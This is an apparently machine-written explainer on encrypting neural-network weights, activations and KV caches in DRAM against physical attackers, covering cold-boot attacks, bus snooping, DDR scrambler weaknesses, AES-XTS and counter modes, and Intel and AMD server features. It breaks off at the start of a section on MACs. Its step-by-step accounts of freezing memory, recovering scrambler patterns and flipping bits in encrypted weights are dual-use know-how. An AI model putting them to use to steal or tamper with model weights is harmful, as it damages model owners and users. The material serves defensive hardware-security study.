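# Memory encryption for neural networks: protecting weights and activations in DRAM from physical attacks

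## What can someone with physical access read from a machine running a neural network?

Memory encryption is a hardware technique in which a processor encrypts data before sending it to main memory and decrypts it when reading it back. It protects the data from people with physical access to the machine, who could remove the memory chips or probe the wires that lead to them. Makers of laptop and server processors have built it into their products for about a decade. It is now also used to protect neural networks, because nearly everything of value in a running network is in main memory, and the network's owner often runs it on hardware that somebody else controls, such as a rented server or a computer inside a customer's car.

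A neural network computes its answer by multiplying an input, layer after layer, with a large, fixed set of numbers called weights. Training a leading model to produce these weights takes months of work and millions of dollars, but copying them costs almost nothing. Anyone who has the weights and knows how the layers fit together can run the model, adapt it, sell access to it or look for weaknesses. *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (Zuo, Hua and colleagues, 2020) points out that attackers who try to fool a network with tiny changes to its input succeed far more often when they know its insides.

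### Where a running model keeps its data

A language model with 70 billion weights at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes (GB) on disk, probably in an encrypted file. When the operator starts the service, the server's central processor (CPU) reads the file, decrypts it and places the weights in its own DRAM, the main memory chips outside the processor die. The CPU then sends them to a graphics processor (GPU), which does the arithmetic, over PCIe, the standard link between a CPU and the cards plugged into a server. The GPU writes the weights into its own DRAM, where they stay unchanged for as long as the service runs, as *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes.

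When a user's request arrives, the CPU holds its text in DRAM, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes these to the GPU. The GPU fetches the first layer's weights from DRAM in small blocks and multiplies them with the input to get intermediate results, called activations. These are the input to the next layer, and so on to the last layer, which produces the next token of the answer. The GPU then repeats the whole pass for each following token.

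The processor accesses DRAM so often because it has little memory on its own die. *Tessera* (Naskar, 2026) reports that the neural-network accelerators in two of NVIDIA's Jetson boards, small computers for robots and vehicles, each use 4 megabytes (MB) of on-chip memory. The 70 GB model is about 17,500 times larger. The processor also writes activations to DRAM when they don't fit on the die.

A language model also keeps a KV cache there, which stores intermediate results for every token so far so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text at each step. Suppose the model has 80 layers and saves two lists of 1,024 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes per number. The cache then takes up about 0.33 MB per token, or 3.3 GB for a conversation of 10,000 tokens. Twenty of these conversations at once take up 66 GB, nearly as much as the weights.

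The memory of a machine running a neural network holds two kinds of secret. The weights belong to the model's owner and are the same on every server that runs the model, so one poorly secured site is enough to expose them. The activations and the KV cache change constantly and derive from what users typed, and the CPU's DRAM also holds the plain text of each request.

### Modules on a board and stacks in a package

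Every DRAM read and write passes through the memory controller, which is part of the processor. The controller connects to the memory chips through the memory bus, a set of wires that carries addresses, commands and data. How easily an attacker can reach those wires depends on how the memory is mounted.

In most servers and desktop computers, DRAM sits on small circuit boards called modules, which plug into sockets on the main board. Someone with physical access can pull a module out or insert a device between it and the socket. Phones, cars, many laptops and often graphics cards have memory chips soldered to a circuit board instead. Removing these chips takes tools and some skill, but the wires to them still run across the board.

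High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which the large data-centre GPUs use, has no socket. The manufacturer stacks the DRAM chips and mounts the stacks in the same package as the processor, a few millimetres away, with a thousand or more very fine data wires per stack. In *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, a survey of attacks on neural-network chips, Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2024) write that bus snooping and tampering do not apply to memory inside the package, and that some security designs therefore treat HBM as being as safe as the processor itself. NVIDIA also relies on this judgement. Jain and colleagues point out that on NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs the weights sit in HBM as plaintext even in the secure mode, and argue that hardware probing or a firmware bypass could recover them. The two views can both be right, because probing HBM means opening the package of an expensive GPU and keeping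 it working, which is far harder than fitting a board into a socket.

A machine with HBM still has ordinary DRAM attached to its CPU. The weights pass through this DRAM on their way to the GPU, and a copy can remain there until other data overwrites it. On small devices, the CPU and the accelerator share one set of DRAM chips, which holds all their data.

### Who can reach the hardware

The attacker with the most freedom is the one who has the device at home, whether a thief or the buyer. Zuo and colleagues give the example of a person who dismantles their own self-driving car to look into its computer. Such a person has plenty of time, can ruin a few units while learning, and can reach the memory chips, the bus and usually the software. Naskar showed that software access can be enough to read the weights. On a Jetson AGX Xavier, he loaded three small networks, two for images and one for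 text, looked up the physical addresses of their weights through a standard interface and read them from the shared DRAM. Every byte matched. The method needed administrator rights but no software flaw and no probe. Ordinary memory encryption would not have stopped it, because the memory controller decrypts data for any software that has permission to read it. Naskar proposes placing the decryption on the path that leads only to the accelerator.

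A data-centre insider, such as a technician employed by the cloud company, works under tighter constraints, because visits are short, there may be cameras, and a server that goes offline raises an alarm. But a technician has legitimate reasons to open machines, and the model's owner, who rents the server and controls only the software, cannot check what happened while the machine was open. The insider can easily reach the CPU's memory modules and the PCIe slots, but HBM is much harder to reach. The insider can also leave a recording device in place and return later for the data.

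An attacker in the supply chain can install a doctored memory module or board before the hardware reaches its owner. Earlier in the chain, an attacker can hide a malicious circuit, called a hardware trojan, in the chip itself. Lee and colleagues note that chip makers buy design blocks from other companies and outsource fabrication, and that a trojan that rarely triggers can pass normal factory tests. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (2025) describes a trojan that copies weights from on-chip memory and hides them, a few bytes at a time, in the device's ordinary radio transmissions. Memory encryption does not prevent this, because the weights are already decrypted on the chip.

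Courts, police and intelligence services can also compel access. An authority that seizes a running server has the same access as an insider, as much time as a thief, and a laboratory. It can also order people to hand over what they hold, including encryption keys. Such an order can reach any key except one that the processor generates itself and never releases, provided the manufacturer has kept no way to get into the processor.

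Defences against all of these attackers usually treat everything on the processor die as safe and everything off it as hostile. Naskar's threat model is typical in doing this and in excluding attacks that cut the chip open, disturb it with electrical glitches or alter it before delivery. However, *SRAM Has No Chill* presents an attack that recovers secrets from on-chip memory by exploiting the separate power supplies of different parts of a chip. According to Lee and colleagues, researchers have so far shown this kind of attack only on general-purpose processors.

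### Cold-boot attacks

A DRAM cell stores one bit as electric charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the memory controller refreshes every cell many times a second. Data can survive for seconds after the power is cut, although most engineers used to assume it vanished immediately. For *Lest We Remember* (2008), Halderman, Schoen and colleagues filled the memory of six computers, built between 1999 and 2007, with a known pattern, cut the power and counted the wrong bits. At normal operating temperature, complete data loss took between about 2.5 and 35 seconds, depending on the machine. When they cooled the chips to about −50 °C with an upturned can of air duster, fewer than 1% of bits had typically decayed after ten minutes without power. A module in liquid nitrogen had lost 0.17% of its bits after an hour.

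That is long enough to steal the contents, and the group did it in several ways. An attacker can restart the machine from a USB drive into a tiny program that copies memory before anything overwrites it. Briefly cutting the power first prevents the operating system from erasing secrets as it shuts down. If the machine's start-up firmware clears memory, the attacker can chill the modules and move them to a computer that doesn't. Servers often clear memory at start-up because their error-correcting memory needs a known starting state, but the chips in these modules lose data in the same way as other memory chips.

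Halderman and colleagues rebuilt damaged disk encryption keys from related values that software keeps next to them in memory. A key is short, but one wrong bit makes it useless. Weights have no such related values to repair them from. A 70 GB model is 560 billion bits, and at the 99.9% accuracy they reached with cooled chips after a minute, 560 million of those bits would be wrong. However, *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* cites experiments in which networks were quite resilient to flipped bits in their weights. An attacker who copies the memory of several servers running the same model could also compare the copies and correct most errors by majority. The harder part is probably keeping all the memory modules cold, because a server spreads its data over many of them.

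### Why scrambling is not encryption

Cold-boot attacks became harder for a few years, partly by accident, when processors for DDR3 memory began to scramble data. They did this because long runs of identical bits cause electrical noise on fast memory buses. The memory controller combines the data with a pseudo-random pattern by exclusive-or (XOR), which flips each data bit wherever the pattern has a 1, and applies the same operation on reads to restore the original. The pattern depends on the memory address and on a seed that changes at start-up. This looks a lot like encryption, and an Intel datasheet even said the scrambler served to "encrypt/protect the contents of memory".

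Scrambling did not protect memory on Intel's DDR3 systems, where only 16 different 64-byte patterns covered an entire memory channel. Reading a scrambled module on an identical machine after a restart cancelled most of the variation, leaving all of memory scrambled with effectively a single pattern. In *Lest We Forget*, Bauer, Gruhn and Freiling (2016) needed at most 128 bytes of known content to undo the scrambling completely, and reduced this to about 50.

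With DDR4, Intel used 4,096 patterns per channel and removed the cancellation. In 2017, *Cold Boot Attacks are Still Hot*, by Yitbarek, Aga and colleagues, broke that version too, on Skylake processors. Scrambling XORs data with a pattern, so a block of zeros, which is very common in memory, is stored as the pattern itself. These blocks can be recognized because of a flaw in the patterns. If each 16-byte stretch of a pattern is cut into two-byte words, the first word XOR the second always equals the fifth XOR the sixth, and three similar equations hold. Other blocks rarely satisfy these equations. Less than 16 MB of a memory image was enough to collect all the patterns, even on a heavily loaded machine.

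The group then used the patterns to find the keys of an encrypted disk volume in the memory of a locked-down test machine. Searching 8 GB took an eight-core server about 21 hours. They also tested how well five DDR3 and two DDR4 modules retained data. At normal temperature, the modules lost a significant part of their data within 3 seconds, but modules chilled to −25 °C kept 90 to 99% of their charge during a transfer of about 5 seconds.

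Scrambling is weaker than encryption because an observer can work out its patterns from the output. Without the key, nobody can predict a proper cipher's patterns, however many earlier ones they have seen. The scrambler has only 4,096 patterns, and they come from shift registers, simple circuits whose output obeys linear equations. A 16 GB module on one channel contains about 268 million 64-byte blocks, so each pattern covers some 65,000 of them. XORing two blocks with the same pattern cancels it and leaves the XOR of their original contents. A network with many zero weights would expose even more of the patterns, because a block of zeros is stored as the pattern itself.

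The evidence on newer memory is thinner and mixed. In *Research of RAM data remanence times, part 2* (2025), the firmware company 3mdeb tested six DDR4 and six DDR5 modules at about 18 °C, without cooling. Eleven lost everything within a few seconds, including three desktop DDR5 modules that had nothing left even when power was restored immediately. In the remaining module, a 4 GB DDR4, 94% of the bits were still correct after 20 seconds, and the data took two minutes to decay fully. A larger module from the same product line lost its contents almost at once. 3mdeb ran each test only once. In *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* (2025), the company found no practical difference between DDR4 and DDR5 and advised people to stay near a machine for two minutes after shutting it down. That is reasonable advice against a passer-by, but it may not be enough against an attacker who cools the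 memory with a can of air duster, because cooling extended data retention from seconds to minutes in every earlier study.

An attacker can also read memory chips that are soldered to the board. In the 2023 REcon talk *Ice Ice Baby*, Ang Cui and Yuanzhe Wu of Red Balloon Security presented a robot, built for under $1,000, that chills the soldered DDR1, DDR2 or DDR3 chips of a running device to −50 °C, lifts them off all at once and reads them with a programmable chip. They used it on a Siemens industrial controller and recovered firmware that the maker had encrypted in storage. According to *Cryo-Mechanical Memory Extraction Against Modern Embedded Systems*, the method can extend to DDR4 and DDR5 with more expensive reading equipment. Cui says in Tom's Hardware's *Robot Steals RAM Data by Freezing Chips in Chilling Cybersecurity Demo* that encrypted memory defeats the attack.

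### Listening on the memory bus

A cold-boot attack interrupts the machine and yields one snapshot of memory. In bus snooping, the attacker instead connects a probe or an interposer (a small circuit board between the processor and the memory module) and continuously records memory traffic while the model keeps serving users. The probe changes no data, so it leaves nothing for software to detect.

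Snooping on the memory bus lets an attacker copy an unprotected model's weights directly. A conventional model reads all its weights from DRAM for each token it generates, so the full 70 GB crosses the bus in a single pass. Models that activate only some of their parts for each token take longer to capture in full. Jain and colleagues point out that common serving software stores weights in large contiguous regions and reads them in the same order each time, which is enough to tell where each layer begins and ends and what shape it has. If the controller scrambles its data, the snooper has to undo the scrambling first, and can exploit the same weaknesses to do so.

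Speed is the main obstacle. At ten tokens per second, the model above moves 700 GB every second, more than any simple recorder can store. But because the weights do not change, a recorder that captures a different hundredth of them on each pass has them all after a hundred tokens, or ten seconds. A controller usually spreads its data over several channels, so the attacker needs a probe on each channel or has to make several visits.

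Zuo and colleagues base their defence on the assumption that a snooper on a graphics card's memory bus obtains the whole model, but they do not demonstrate this. An attack has been demonstrated on the neighbouring PCIe link, where Jain and colleagues report that Hermes rebuilt networks without loss from the traffic alone. PCIe gives a snooper fewer opportunities, however, because the weights cross it only once, when the service starts. A snooper who arrives later has to wait for a restart or cause one.

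### What protected memory has to guarantee

Someone with physical access can also change the contents of DRAM. Lee and colleagues list several ways, including altering traffic on the wires and flipping bits in the chips with lasers or electromagnetic pulses. A few well-chosen changes to the weights can drastically alter a network's answers. Engineers therefore distinguish between several security guarantees.

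Confidentiality means that an outsider who obtains the stored or transmitted data learns nothing of its content. Integrity means that nobody can alter the data without the processor detecting it. Freshness means that a read returns the latest value written. It is a separate guarantee because an attacker can record a valid encrypted block and put it back after the processor has written something else there. Such replays matter little for fixed weights until the owner loads a new version, but they are a constant concern for a KV cache, which changes with every token. Yitbarek and colleagues proposed replacing scramblers with a real but simple cipher to stop cold-boot attacks, and acknowledged that it would not detect replays.

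A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a machine whose code and data the machine's operator is not supposed to read or alter. Attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, of which software and protections are running. A model's owner can, for example, withhold the decryption key for the weights until a remote server produces a valid attestation. Neither a TEE nor attestation necessarily protects against someone with a probe. AMD's TEE for servers, SEV-SNP, is not designed to protect against physical attacks. *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) reports that AMD still considered such attacks out of scope after researchers used an interposer to get at data that the server had encrypted.

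## How does a memory controller encrypt data on its way to DRAM?

Processor makers protect data in DRAM by adding a cipher engine to the memory controller, which encrypts the data with AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard. AES uses a secret key to turn 16 bytes of data into 16 bytes of ciphertext, and anyone who has the key can reverse the operation. Because every DRAM access passes through the controller, encrypting data there protects it both in the memory chips and on the bus that leads to them.

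### One write and one read

Processors usually move data to and from DRAM in lines of 64 bytes. Suppose a server's CPU runs a small network and has just computed 32 activations of two bytes each, which fill one line. The CPU core stores them as plaintext in a cache, a small, fast memory on the processor die. To make room for other data, the cache eventually passes the line to the memory controller, along with its physical address, which identifies its location in DRAM. The cipher engine splits the line into four 16-byte blocks and encrypts them using the key and the address. The controller then sends the address and the 64 bytes of ciphertext over the bus, and the DRAM chips store the ciphertext like any other data.

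When the next layer needs the activations, the core checks the cache for the line. If the line is no longer there, the controller sends the line's address over the bus and the DRAM chips return the ciphertext. The engine decrypts it with the same key and address, and the plaintext goes to the cache and then to the core. To change one number in a line that is only in DRAM, the processor normally reads the whole line into the cache, changes the number there and later writes all 64 bytes back.

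Software runs unchanged with this encryption because programs still work with plaintext in the caches, addresses stay the same, and the ciphertext takes up the same amount of space as the data. Intel (2026) says in its memory encryption specification that existing systems and applications are supported without modification. The only difference a program could measure is a slightly longer wait for data from DRAM.

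This transparency limits the protection. An Intel white paper lists operating system malware as a threat that the company's memory encryption does not address. The controller also decrypts data for devices, so weights that a GPU fetches from the CPU's memory cross the PCIe link in plaintext unless something else encrypts that link.

### Where the key comes from

The key must never appear in DRAM or anywhere that ordinary software can read it. *AMD Memory Encryption* (Kaplan, Powell and Woller, 2021) describes a second, much smaller processor on the processor die, the AMD Secure Processor, which generates a random key at every system reset with a hardware random number generator. It keeps the key in dedicated registers that programs on the main cores cannot read, and the key never leaves the chip unencrypted.

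In Intel's chips, an on-die security engine derives the key from a secret fused into each chip at the factory and a value that changes at every restart. That value can come from the processor or from the machine's start-up firmware, and each processor in a multi-processor server has its own key (Intel, 2026).

DRAM keeps its power and contents during standby, so Intel's specification lets the firmware restore the old key when the machine wakes. It calls for a new key after a restart, but lets the firmware keep the old one for memory modules that retain data without power, whose contents would otherwise be lost.

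Memory encryption defeats both usual forms of cold-boot attack. If the attacker chills the modules and moves them to another computer, that computer lacks the key and can only copy ciphertext. If the attacker restarts the same machine from a USB drive, the controller already has a new key when the copying program starts, so decrypting the old contents produces noise. The copied data can't contain the memory key, unlike the disk encryption keys that Halderman and colleagues recovered. This protection works only if memory encryption is turned on, which on many machines is done in the firmware settings.

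### AES-XTS

Applying AES to each 16-byte block separately, with only the key, is not enough. Xuan, Xuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* that equal blocks would then give equal ciphertext. An attacker could find the zeros in a memory image of a network with many zero weights, because the same 16 bytes would appear repeatedly.

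AES-XTS avoids this by mixing a value called a tweak into each block, before and after encryption. The tweak depends on the address. In the notation of *XTS mode revisited* (2025), slightly simplified, the formula is:

`ciphertext = E_K1(data XOR T) XOR T`

E_K1 is AES encryption under the key K1. T is the tweak, which the engine makes by encrypting the address under a second key, K2. To decrypt, the engine XORs the ciphertext with T, applies AES decryption under K1, and XORs the result with T again.

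A 64-byte line needs four different tweaks, but the engine encrypts the address only once, to produce the first. It gets the other three by repeatedly multiplying the first by a constant, α, in finite-field arithmetic on 128-bit numbers. Each multiplication is very simple in hardware because the circuit only shifts the number by one bit and, if a 1 drops off the end, XORs in a fixed value.

| Block | Bytes of the line | Tweak | Ciphertext |
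|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–15 | `T0 = E_K2(address)` | `E_K1(D0 XOR T0) XOR T0` |
| 1 | 16–31 | `T1 = T0 × α` | `E_K1(D1 XOR T1) XOR T1` |
| 2 | 32–47 | `T2 = T1 × α` | `E_K1(D2 XOR T2) XOR T2` |
| 3 | 48–63 | `T3 = T2 × α` | `E_K1(D3 XOR T3) XOR T3` |

A line of 64 zero bytes now becomes four blocks of ciphertext that look unrelated, and the same line at another address becomes four different blocks. So an attacker can no longer exploit blocks of zeros as Yitbarek and colleagues did in scrambled memory. Two servers that run the same model also hold different ciphertext because their keys differ.

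Because of the XOR after encryption, a ciphertext block that an attacker copies to another address decrypts to noise. Without that XOR, the processor would read the original data XORed with the tweaks of both addresses. Flipping a single bit of the ciphertext also garbles the whole 16-byte block, so an attacker cannot choose what the altered data will be.

XTS comes from disk encryption. NIST, the US standards institute, describes it as a mode for storage devices that was not intended for other purposes, such as encrypting data in transit. Like a disk, memory needs ciphertext that fits in the same space as the data, but a memory bus also carries data in transit. This matters because XTS is deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address under the same key always gives the same ciphertext. According to Intel's technical paper, XTS works best when a physical attacker sees the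 ciphertext only once, as in a cold-boot attack, and an attacker who watches for longer can build up a dictionary for each 16-byte block.

### Counter mode

In counter mode, the data never goes through AES at all. The engine encrypts the address and a version number, which goes up by one with every write to that address, and uses the result as a pad. It then XORs the pad with the data:

`ciphertext = data XOR E_K(address, version number)`

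On a read, the engine computes the same pad and XORs it with the ciphertext, which cancels the pad and leaves the data. The pad for a line takes four AES operations, one for each 16-byte block, and each operation uses the block's position as part of the address. Even if a new activation equals the old one, the ciphertext changes because the version number has changed.

The scheme is insecure if the controller uses a pad twice. In the following single-byte example, the controller writes one value to an address and later overwrites it with another without changing the version number, so both writes use the same pad.

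| | First write | Second write |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 0011 1100 | 0001 1010 |
| Pad (the same both times) | 1011 0111 | 1011 0111 |
| Ciphertext | 1000 1011 | 1010 1101 |

An attacker who records both ciphertexts can XOR them and get 0010 0110, which is the XOR of the two data bytes. The repeated pad cancels out, just as a repeated scrambler pattern does, no matter how strong AES is.

An attacker can often recover two secrets from their XOR, particularly if one of them is predictable. *Counter-light Memory Encryption* (Wang, Kotra and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an operating system that fills a page of memory with zeros before giving it to a program. The ciphertext of a zero is the pad itself, so the attacker can read whatever the program writes next if it is encrypted with the same pad. Many neural networks also produce large numbers of zeros, because they replace every negative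 activation with zero. A buffer that holds one layer's activations and then the next layer's would leak the second set wherever the first was zero.

The address has to go into the pad for the same reason. Naskar proves that if every line of a model's weights has the same pad, XORing two encrypted lines reveals the contents of one wherever the other is zero. His Tessera design therefore makes each pad from a 96-bit number that belongs to the model and a 32-bit number that counts 64-byte lines. A chip would also have to include the position of each 16-byte block within the line, which the published formula leaves out, so that the four parts of a pad differ from each other and from those of neighbouring lines.

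Tessera can use one version number for a whole model because the weights do not change after loading. For activations and the KV cache, the controller needs a version number that changes with every write, and it must keep that number for as long as the data exists because decrypting the line requires the same pad. Version numbers need not be secret, so common designs store them unencrypted in DRAM, which takes up space and adds memory traffic.

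Storing version numbers in DRAM also gives an attacker something to tamper with. If an attacker with access to the bus restores an old version number just before a write, the controller increments it and reuses an earlier pad. Wang and colleagues analyze this case and conclude that the controller must check a version number before using it for a write. Counter mode is also easier to manipulate than XTS, since flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted data. A MAC can reveal such a change, so a strong MAC is more important in counter mode.

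Intel used counter mode in the original SGX, its technology for isolating parts of a program from the rest of the machine. Intel's later memory encryption and AMD's encrypt data without version numbers. Wang and colleagues call these schemes "counterless" and attribute their wide adoption to the memory traffic they save.

### How long a read takes

A write can take a little longer without slowing the program, because the core does not wait for the line to reach DRAM. But on a read, the core may stall until the data arrives.

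With XTS, the engine can compute the tweak while the DRAM chips are fetching the line, because this needs only the address. But the main AES step takes the ciphertext as input, so it cannot begin until the ciphertext arrives, and its full duration adds to the wait. Wang and colleagues measured this on a server with an Intel Silver 4314 processor by switching Total Memory Encryption, Intel's XTS-based scheme, on and off. Their test program followed a chain of addresses through 128 MB of data, far more than the 24 MB cache could hold, so each access had to go to DRAM and wait for the previous one to finish. Encryption added 10 nanoseconds (ns) to each access.

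Twelve programs that access memory unpredictably, such as searches through social-network graphs, ran at 91% of their unencrypted speed on average. AES performs 14 rounds of calculation with a 256-bit key, compared with 10 for a 128-bit key. In a simulation with a correspondingly longer delay of 14 ns, the average slowdown rose to 13%. The vendors' estimates are milder. Intel's specification describes the overall impact as "likely to be relatively small" but highly dependent on workload, and Kaplan and colleagues also expect a very small effect.

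The difference comes mostly from how programs read memory. If a processor can predict the next addresses, it requests those lines early, and the engine decrypts them before the core needs them. Neural networks usually read weights in long, predictable runs. One megabyte takes about 39 microseconds to arrive at 25.6 GB per second, so an extra 10 ns for decryption lengthens the transfer by less than 0.03%. The delay stays this small only if the engines decrypt as fast as the bus delivers data, and an accelerator with very fast memory needs many engines to keep up.

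In counter mode, the engine can prepare the pad during the DRAM access, leaving only an XOR when the data arrives. Naskar checked whether there is enough time for this on three machines. On a laptop processor, an Intel i9-12900H, making a 64-byte pad with AES-256 took 4.2 ns and a DRAM access took 71.6 ns. The times were 16.8 and 43.2 ns on a Jetson AGX Xavier, and 12.1 and 38.7 ns on a Jetson AGX Orin. He then simulated 100,000 consecutive reads with random variation in both times, and fewer than 0.1% had to wait for a pad. The AES times come from software running on the machines' CPUs, which stood in for a cipher engine that nobody has built yet. The simulation also leaves out delays from requests competing for the same DRAM chips. Even so, the margin is wide on all three machines, at least 26 ns.

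This advantage depends on the controller already having the version number. Otherwise, the controller has to fetch it from DRAM, and that request goes out late because the controller first checks a small cache of recent version numbers. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, the version number arrived after the data in 22% of reads from DRAM. Fetching it reduced the irregular programs' performance by 7% on average, almost as much as counterless encryption did. An accelerator can avoid this fetch for weights by keeping one on-chip version number for the whole model.

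### Counter-light Encryption

Wang and colleagues proposed Counter-light Encryption to get the short decryption time of counter mode without fetching version numbers from DRAM on reads. It uses the extra chips that server memory modules have for correcting errors. A DDR5 server module typically stores 16 bytes of error-correction data with each 64-byte line. An earlier design, Synergy, fills these 16 bytes with an 8-byte MAC and 8 bytes of parity, which is the XOR of the line's eight 8-byte pieces and the MAC. If one chip fails, the controller can rebuild the missing piece from the others.

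Counter-light Encryption also XORs the line's version number into the parity. When the line arrives, the controller XORs the parity with the data and the MAC. This cancels everything except the version number, so the version number travels with the data without using extra space or bus traffic.

When the version number arrives with the data, computing the whole pad from scratch would delay decryption. The design therefore makes the pad from two AES results, one for the address and one for the version number. The engine computes the first during the DRAM access and gets the second from a 4-kilobyte on-chip table of precomputed results for 128 version numbers. This small table is enough because millions of lines can share the same version number, and the controller raises version numbers on writes to values in the table. If the version number is in the table, the pad is ready 0.75 ns after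 the full line arrives.

Writes still require extra memory accesses, because the controller must check and update a separate, protected copy of each version number in DRAM. The controller therefore counts memory accesses over 100-microsecond periods. When traffic exceeds 60% of the maximum, the controller switches to counterless encryption for writes and stores a reserved value in place of the version number to indicate how to decrypt the line later.

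The group tested the design in a simulator with four processor cores and 128 GB of memory, running the same twelve programs. Eight were graph algorithms on a data set resembling Facebook's network, and four came from standard benchmark collections. Each ran for 20 milliseconds of simulated time after a warm-up. With memory that could deliver 25.6 GB per second, Counter-light Encryption averaged 98% of unencrypted performance. This was 8.6% faster than counterless encryption with 128-bit keys and 13% faster than with 256-bit keys. The network simulator omnetpp lost the most performance, up to 5%.

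In another test, with memory speed cut to 6.4 GB per second to make bandwidth scarce, Counter-light Encryption was at most 1.4% slower than counterless encryption because it wrote 91% of lines without version numbers. With the switching disabled, it lost an average of 20% in performance against counterless encryption, and 51% on omnetpp. On a separate set of programs with regular access patterns, Counter-light Encryption ran at 99.5% of unencrypted speed and counterless encryption at 96.6%.

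None of the programs was a neural network, and the twelve irregular ones used only 22% of the available bandwidth on average without encryption. An accelerator running a large model often uses nearly all of it. Loading a model is also one long burst of writes, which would probably exceed the 60% threshold. Most of the weights would then be stored in counterless form and stay that way, since nothing rewrites them, so every later read would take the slower path. A different rule for weights could fix this, but Wang and colleagues did not test one.

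The design also combines its two AES results with a new circuit. The group tried to break the simplest case with an automated equation solver, which had not succeeded after two months. That is encouraging, but much weaker evidence of security than the decades of public attacks that AES has withstood.

### What Intel and AMD servers encrypt

Intel and AMD each offer one encryption mode with a single key for the machine's memory and another with separate keys for virtual machines. A virtual machine is a software-defined computer that shares a physical server with others, and is what most cloud customers rent. A program called a hypervisor, which normally belongs to the cloud company, runs the virtual machines and divides the hardware between them.

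| Feature | Cipher | Keys | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel TME | AES-XTS, 128- or 256-bit keys | One per processor | All DRAM, apart from an optional excluded range |
| Intel TME-MK | AES-XTS, 128- or 256-bit keys | Many, which software assigns to pages | Each page under its assigned key |
| AMD SME | AES with an address tweak | One | Pages that the operating system or hypervisor marks |
| AMD TSME | AES with an address tweak | One | All DRAM |
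| AMD SEV | AES with an address tweak | One per virtual machine | The virtual machine's private pages |

Intel's basic feature is Total Memory Encryption (TME), which its server processors have offered since the third generation of Xeon Scalable chips. The firmware chooses the key length and turns TME on early in the boot process, and the settings then stay locked until the next reset. The firmware can also exclude one range of addresses from encryption, mainly for memory that the operating system does not use.

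The multi-key version, TME-MK, builds on the same engine. Intel (2022) introduced it to business PCs with its 12th-generation vPro processors, and Intel's (2026) datasheet for the Core Series 3 specifies 256-bit keys. Software assigns a key number to each memory page of 4 kilobytes or more, and the processor carries that number in the upper bits of the page's physical address. The cipher engine uses the number to look up the key in an on-chip table that software cannot read. The architecture allows up to 32,767 keys, though each processor supports its own fixed number.

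TME-MK alone does not protect a customer from the cloud company, because the hypervisor decides which key goes with which page and can read a customer's memory by using the customer's key number. Intel's TEE for virtual machines, TDX (Trust Domain Extensions), prevents such reads by reserving some of the key numbers for a special processor mode.

With AMD's Secure Memory Encryption (SME), the operating system or hypervisor chooses which pages to encrypt by setting one bit in each page's address. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *AMD Memory Encryption*, the hardware decrypts a marked page on every read from DRAM and encrypts it on every write. Transparent SME (TSME) ignores the bit and encrypts every page, so the machine's owner can switch it on in the firmware under any operating system.

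Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) gives each virtual machine its own key. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), the Secure Processor generates the key when the virtual machine starts, so even two machines with identical software get different keys. It then delivers the key to the cipher engine by loading it into a slot in the memory controller, through a hardware connection that the hypervisor cannot use. Inside the processor, where the data is plaintext, the hardware tags each cache line with the number of the virtual machine that owns it. According to Kaplan and colleagues, if the hypervisor reads a private page, it gets the encrypted form.

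AMD lists 128-bit AES in XEX mode for its first EPYC server processors, the 7001 series. XTS derives from XEX, which uses one key for both the data and the tweak. The 8004 and 9004 series moved to AES-XTS with 256-bit keys. The number of keys rose from 15 in the first generation to 509 in the second and 1,006 in the 8004 and 9004 series, so a large server can now give each of hundreds of virtual machines its own key.

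Whether data in memory is encrypted still depends on where the memory is and how the owner has configured it. According to Intel's specification, some types of memory, and memory behind an external controller, may not be encrypted. The firmware reports to the operating system which regions the processor can encrypt. AMD added encryption for memory attached through CXL, an expansion link for servers, only with the 8004 and 9004 series. Intel lets the firmware bypass the machine-wide key while the other keys remain active, because this can speed up access on some processors. The hypervisor's data and everything else without its own key number then go to DRAM as plaintext.

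## How does a processor notice that memory has been altered or rolled back?

Encryption alone does not let a processor detect that someone has changed its memory. The cipher engine decrypts any 64 bytes that arrive from DRAM into 64 bytes of plaintext, and neither AES-XTS nor counter mode signals that the result is wrong. *Report on the Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Mouha and Dworkin, 2023), a review for NIST, found that many people in online forums wrongly believed damaged ciphertext always decrypts to something useless. It points out that disk encryption returns some plaintext whatever happens to the ciphertext, which can be dangerous. The same is true of memory encryption.

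### What a changed ciphertext does to a weight

Many networks store each weight as an 8-bit integer and multiply it by a scale to get the real value. Flipping bit j of this integer, counting from zero, changes it by 2^j, and flipping the sign bit moves the weight by half its range (*SANAI*, 2026).

In counter mode, flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted data. Suppose a signed 8-bit weight is 5, or 0000 0101 in binary. Flipping the top bit gives 1000 0101, which is −123. If the scale maps 127 to 0.5, the weight changes from about 0.02 to −0.48. The attacker only needs to know where the weight is stored. An attacker who also knows its value, perhaps because the network is public, can replace it with any other value by XORing the ciphertext with the old and new values. NIST describes modes with this property as malleable.

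Under AES-XTS, the same flip turns all sixteen weights in the 16-byte block into random numbers between −128 and 127, with an average magnitude of 64, whereas most weights in a trained network are close to zero. If the weights are 16-bit floating-point numbers with a five-bit exponent, the block holds eight of them. The flip then has a 22% chance of turning at least one into infinity or "not a number", which would spread through the following layers and probably ruin the answer. An attacker has much less control than in counter mode, but can still choose which block to damage and try again with different flips. Each attempt has an even chance of setting any particular bit to the value they want.

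The error-correcting codes in server memory do not solve this problem. *MILR* (2020), which presents a method for repairing the weights of image-recognition networks, points out that one uncorrected bit error in XTS ciphertext becomes many errors in the same decrypted block, which ordinary codes cannot handle. The codes also involve no secret, so an attacker who can change the data in DRAM can store a matching code beside it.

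### Message authentication codes

A message authentication code (MAC) is a checksum that depends on a secret key. Hua, Umar and colleagues (2022), in *MGX*, a design for protecting accelerator memory, give the usual form:

`MAC = H_K(ciphertext, address, version number)`

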